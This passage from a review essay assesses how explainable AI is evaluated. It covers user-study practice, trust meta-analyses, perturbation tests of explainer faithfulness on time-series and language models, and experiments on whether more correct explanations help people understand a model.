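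The survey therefore includes a seven-part checklist for planning a study:

1. **Questions:** what the researchers want to find out, and whether they need human participants to do so.
2. **Setup:** the type of study and the method of analysis.
3. **Tasks and data:** what participants will do, what those tasks can measure and how to check that participants understand them.
4. **Data collection:** what to record and how to protect privacy.
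5. **Ethics:** approval and consent.
6. **Participants:** expertise, diversity, selection and payment.
7. **Reproducibility:** how others can repeat the study and whether they can see the results.

The checklist is general enough that a team could complete it and still repeat the mistakes that the two reviews found. It has no questions about the number of participants, the comparison group, or whether to measure trust in the model separately from trust in the explanation.

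The accompanying template for reporting results has spaces for the number of participants and the conditions and controls, and separate boxes for the trustworthiness of the model, the trustworthiness of the explanation and the faithfulness of the explanation. Researchers don't have to test all of these, but readers can see at once which boxes are empty. Sperrle and colleagues also ask authors to define words like "trustworthiness", state what they did not evaluate and publish their study materials. They ask the research community to value replications and to stop expecting a single paper to evaluate every part of a complex system.

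### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254, had tested explanations on people.

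That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search required a word such as "user" or "human" right before, or one word away from, a term such as "test", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "user study" or "participants". It would also have missed the abstract of the placebic-explanation experiment, which mentions "a lab study". Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may be imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 percent. They also cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues of about 300 papers from top AI conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. That review seems a better guide to how often people who propose new methods test them with users.

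Thirteen of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues examined did not give the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. Some researchers used tests that an explanation could pass without being true. They asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

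Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and criticised a lack of validated questionnaires, common standards and documentation. They also distinguished the core system from the explanation added to it, and concluded that researchers often neglect to evaluate the explanation. Sperrle and colleagues had found much the same in their 2020 review. But the two reviews found different kinds of users, largely because they collected different papers. None of the 65 studies was aimed at AI experts, who were the intended users of about half the application papers in the 2020 review.

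### Whether explanations raise trust, and whether they should

Unlike the earlier reviews, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* They found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.22. They call this "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the results section, and "weak" is correct by the thresholds they cite. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in explainability account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

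The average also covers studies with very different results. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 percent of the variation in results reflects real differences and not chance. Judging by their figures, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the system and the people using it. They also combined very different kinds of evidence, since 60 of the studies measured trust with questionnaires and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. Most importantly, this kind of correlation does not account for whether the trust was deserved.

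Studies of appropriate reliance check whether people follow an AI's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 such studies that used objective measures. Interventions intended to help, such as explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings cannot substitute for these measures. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

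The effect of an explanation can also depend on what else people can see. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which tell people how an input would have to change for the AI to give a different output. Some participants saw a single alternative value, and others saw a range of values. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the information about a case. When the researchers hid key features, participants relied on the AI in most cases, whether or not they had an explanation.

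## Computational tests of whether explanations are faithful

Few user studies have varied the faithfulness of explanations, and doing so requires a way to measure it. In 2019, Schlegel and colleagues ran perturbation tests of five explainers on ten time-series datasets, assuming that altering truly relevant points should sharply reduce a network's accuracy.

### The 2019 experiment

Nine of the data sets came from a public archive and covered subjects such as electrical devices, pedestrian counts and earthquakes. The tenth contained heartbeat recordings. On each data set, Schlegel and colleagues trained a small convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for short patterns anywhere in a series, and a small recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads the series one point at a time. If the paper that introduced a data set included its own network, they used that too. These networks were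 based on ResNet, a deeper convolutional design in which information can skip layers.

The five explainers calculate relevance in different ways:

- Saliency Maps estimate how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly.
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on a recording with its activity on a reference input, and divides the difference in output among the time points.
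- LIME makes many altered copies of the recording and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for them.
- SHAP borrows Shapley values from game theory. It averages how much the output changes when a time point joins different combinations of the others.

Schlegel and colleagues altered every time point whose relevance score was above a threshold, such as the 90th percentile. In two tests, they changed each point separately, either setting it to zero or inverting it by subtracting it from the maximum of the series. A network may also respond to slopes and other patterns that span several points, so they added two tests that altered a whole stretch beginning at each high-scoring point, either reversing the stretch or replacing its values with their average.

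Take an invented series of six points, 3, 8, 6, 4, 2, 5, with relevance scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the third point is above the 90th percentile. With stretches of three points, the four changes would be:

| Change | Resulting series |
|---|---|
| None | 3, 8, 6, 4, 2, 5 |
| Set to zero | 3, 8, **0**, 4, 2, 5 |
| Invert (8 − 6 = 2) | 3, 8, **2**, 4, 2, 5 |
| Reverse the stretch | 3, 8, **2, 4, 6**, 5 |
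| Average the stretch | 3, 8, **4, 4, 4**, 5 |

Reversing turns a falling slope into a rising one, and averaging removes the slope altogether.

Almost any damage to a recording can lower accuracy, so the researchers repeated each test on randomly chosen points, altering as many as before. An explainer passes if

accuracy on original data ≥ accuracy after random changes > accuracy after changes to relevant points

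Suppose a network is right on 90 percent of the original recordings, 80 percent after random changes and 60 percent after changes to the high-scoring points. Changing the high-scoring points lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, but random changes alone lower it by 10, so only the other 20 are evidence for the explainer.

### Which explainers beat random changes

Schlegel and colleagues mainly discuss which explainers caused the largest falls in accuracy. Their results table also includes the random changes, so readers can count how often each explainer met their criterion. Each of the three kinds of network has four tests.

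| Explainer | CNN | RNN | ResNet | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| LRP | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Saliency Maps | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

These counts support the paper's main conclusions, that SHAP works on all the networks and LIME does worst overall, and its view that how well the other three work depends on the type of network. But SHAP's perfect record includes one very narrow win. When the researchers inverted points in the CNN's recordings, SHAP lowered accuracy by 0.46 and random changes by 0.45. Saliency Maps and DeepLIFT also scored 0.45, and LRP scored 0.39. Inverting points lowered this network's accuracy so much that it hardly mattered which points the researchers chose.

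DeepLIFT's result for the RNN looks like a technical failure. Accuracy fell by 0.00 in all four tests, although random changes to the same recordings lowered it by 0.03 to 0.23. If DeepLIFT gave every time point the same score, for example, none would exceed the threshold and the recordings would not change.

Schlegel and colleagues also argue that the two new tests show the expected pattern more clearly. Explainers beat random changes in 25 of 30 comparisons with the new tests, against 16 of 30 with the old ones. The new tests may be better at detecting faithful explanations, or they may just be easier to pass. Schlegel's team calls its results preliminary and gives averages over the data sets without error bars, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise.

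### Recordings unlike the training data

The main objection to perturbation tests is that an altered recording may be unlike anything in the training data. A heart does not produce a normal beat with its tallest spike set to zero. If the network mislabels such a recording, the alteration may have removed the information it was using, or the network may be responding unpredictably to a strange input. Schlegel and colleagues recognized part of this problem, warning that a zero could itself look like an anomaly.

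Comparing the results with those from random changes helps, because random changes also produce strange recordings, though these may not be equally strange. Even an explainer that ignores the network and always marks the highest values in a recording could pass the test, because setting those values to zero creates larger jumps than setting random values to zero.

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, examined how much the method of altering the data matters. They tested seven explainers with 16 such methods on three of the earlier data sets. For each recording, they altered more and more of the high-scoring points until the network changed its label or they had altered the top 75 percent, and then they counted the changed labels.

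The best explanation method depended on the type of change made to the data. On FordA, a set of 3,601 sensor recordings, Saliency Maps did best when the researchers replaced stretches with values far below the normal range, changing 2,088 labels. When they set single points to zero, Occlusion did best, with 2,029 labels changed. Schlegel and Keim compare using the extreme values to an adversarial attack, an input designed to fool a network, and say that it does not show how the network normally makes decisions. They recommend using several kinds of change and name KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, as the best method overall.

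Their tables give a reason to doubt that ranking. When they altered single points in FordA, between 1,743 and 1,746 labels changed for each of the six explainers other than Occlusion, whatever value they substituted. On FordB, a similar set of 3,636 recordings, the figure was nearly always 1,777. Explainers that calculate relevance so differently should not agree so closely if the test measures the quality of their scores.

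A second paper, *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023), proposed a measure that also considers how closely the altered recording correlates with the original, which penalises drastic changes. But one sharp spike in a long recording barely affects the correlation, even though the network may never have seen such a spike. Users also choose the weight of each part of the measure, so two users could rank the same explainers differently.

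### One class changes and the other does not

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, offer an explanation for those nearly identical counts. They suggest that a network can learn to associate particular values, such as zero, with one class. Putting zeros into a recording then confirms its label if it belongs to that class and changes the label if it doesn't. The class sizes they report fit this explanation well, since the smaller class has about 1,754 recordings in FordA and 1,774 in FordB. The changes may have moved nearly every recording into the larger class, whichever points the explainer selected.

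Baer and colleagues tested the idea on four data sets with two networks and five explainers. They altered up to half of each recording, once starting with the most relevant points and once with the least relevant. At each step they recorded the probability that the network gave to its original label. The degradation score is the average gap between the two runs:

degradation score = average of (probability after altering the least relevant points − probability after altering the most relevant points)

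A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the supposedly irrelevant points mattered more. To detect differences between classes, the researchers subtracted a penalty, which for two classes is half the difference between their average scores. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the overall average is 0.5, but the adjusted score is 0.

Many good scores disappeared after this adjustment. When points were set to zero, the score for Occlusion on FordA with the InceptionTime network fell from 0.205 to −0.001, as would be expected if the score were about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. The effect was weaker on a data set of electrical devices with seven classes, where the score in the same test on a ResNet fell only from 0.271 to 0.226. Baer and colleagues caution that averaging over many pairs of classes may hide some of the difference.

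An explainer might also actually explain one class better than the other. To find out, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, made eight artificial data sets by hiding a simple shape, such as a pulse or a wave, in random noise, so they knew where the relevant pattern was. In four data sets the shape was twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They then compared the degradation score with how well the high relevance scores overlapped with the hidden shape.

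Explanations for class 1 had better overlap in seven of the eight data sets, but explanations for class 0 had better degradation scores in six. Correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A good result on a perturbation test was therefore weak evidence that an explainer had found the pattern.

This experiment doesn't establish which measure is wrong, because the network doesn't necessarily use the part of the data that contains the pattern. Suppose a wave lasts 30 time points in one class and 60 in the other. The network could identify the short wave from the fact that the rest of the recording contains only noise. A faithful explainer would then mark some of the noise, and the overlap measure would count this as an error. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that networks may rely on small cues such as the edges of a shape.

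El-Assady and her colleagues have since given perturbation tests a more modest role. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses the tests to make a preliminary ranking of explainers. An analyst then inspects the explanations and edits recordings to see how the network responds. This use of the tests seems sensible, although a misleading ranking could still lead the analyst to the wrong explainer.

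### Explaining a language model's next word

El-Assady has also worked on faithfulness in language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) introduced a version of SHAP that takes grammar into account. It scores each word in a sentence by how much it contributes to the prediction of the next token.

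Ordinary Shapley values use every combination of the other words. SyntaxShap arranges the sentence in a tree, usually with the main verb at the top and the words that depend on it below. When it scores a word, it uses only combinations that fill the tree from the top down. If a six-word sentence has one word on the first level, two on the second and three on the third, a word on the third level has 8 permitted combinations instead of 32. Unlike ordinary Shapley values, the resulting scores do not add up to the model's full output. A weighted version gives more importance to words near the top.

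The main test of faithfulness keeps the highest-scoring words, masks the rest and measures how far the probability of the original prediction drops. A smaller drop means a more faithful explanation. If the model gave "wife" a probability of 0.40 after the full sentence and 0.35 after only the half of the words that the explainer ranked highest, the drop is 0.05. Amara and colleagues added two measures because a sentence can often continue in several sensible ways. One adds up the drops for the ten most likely tokens, and the other counts how many of those ten remain in the top ten.

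They tested the method on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which were already fairly small language models in 2024. The table gives the loss summed over ten tokens when they kept half the words, for two of their three sets of sentences.

| Explainer | Mistral 7B, general statements | Mistral 7B, negation | GPT-2, general statements | GPT-2, negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.501 |
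| Feature Ablation (removes one word at a time) | 0.760 | 0.594 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.786 | 0.684 | 0.283 | 0.251 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.499 | 0.350 | 0.273 |
| Weighted SyntaxShap | 0.674 | 0.449 | 0.429 | 0.259 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral 7B but worse than both simpler methods on GPT-2. The simpler methods did worse than random scores on Mistral 7B, so a good result on one language model is weak evidence of how a method will do on another. The objection to perturbation tests applies here too, since half a sentence is an unusual input. Amara and colleagues tried replacing the missing words with random ones and got similar results, but a sentence full of random words is hardly more natural.

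Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B had ignored a negation, for instance by completing "A father is not a" with "father". They expected a person to assume that "not" had little influence on such a prediction, but SyntaxShap ranked it as the most important word in more than 80 percent of cases. Because SyntaxShap had also done best on the faithfulness test for these sentences, they concluded that faithful explanations need not match human expectations.

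This result could also mean that the word "not" strongly affected the model, but not in the way its meaning requires. For example, it might have made the model more likely to repeat an earlier word. The relevance score would then be correct, and it would be wrong to assume that a word matters to a model only if the model handles its meaning properly.

### Readers who supply their own reasons

Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022) had already warned about this kind of mistake in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, where they argue that people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own ideas about language. For example, the explanation may give only a score for each word, but someone who sees "not" highlighted may conclude that the model understood the negation, because that is why the word would matter to a person.

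Sevastjanova and El-Assady call this rationalization and think language makes it especially likely. Most people know they can't read a raw sensor recording, but everyone who reads a sentence has an intuitive sense of how it works and may not notice that the model processes it differently.

El-Assady and co-authors say that truly understanding a model requires an explanation that is faithful and complete and that takes account of what the reader already believes. A faithful explanation can still fail if it contradicts those beliefs and the reader refuses to change them. An unfaithful explanation does the most harm when the reader accepts it, because a sceptical reader who rejects it learns nothing about the model but avoids a false belief.

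The paper is a thought experiment with no new data, and Sevastjanova and El-Assady admit that its demand for completeness is hard to meet. Their practical suggestions are easier to test. One is to ask readers questions about the model as they go along and offer a different explanation when their answers reveal a misunderstanding. The questions would identify readers who think the model understood "not", provided that the researchers know what the model did.

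### Whether people benefit from more correct explanations

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used an invented AI instead of a real model, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would be. They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked them to predict whether the AI would label each one A or B. The AI labeled a curve A if it contained a peak and B if it contained a valley, placed at random among natural wiggles of similar size. A heatmap showed participants where to look but not what to look for.

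El-Assady and co-authors divided the participants into four groups and shifted the highlighted region so that 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the true location, depending on the group. Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
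|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse with the 70 and 55 percent heatmaps than with fully correct ones. Going from 55 to 70 percent made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. A researcher who improves an explainer's faithfulness score therefore can't assume that users will understand the model better. But the experiment measured correctness by overlap, so its percentages don't correspond to scores on a perturbation test.

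Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the labels correctly, while many of the others were close to guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two reported none, although some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heatmaps, so they could not tell whether the poorer ones were useless or misleading. They also measured understanding rather than trust, but participants' ratings of their own understanding suggest that people could easily trust an AI without understanding it. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement was 40 percent with the 70 percent heatmaps and 37 percent with the 55 percent heatmaps, even though those groups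 had done little better than chance.
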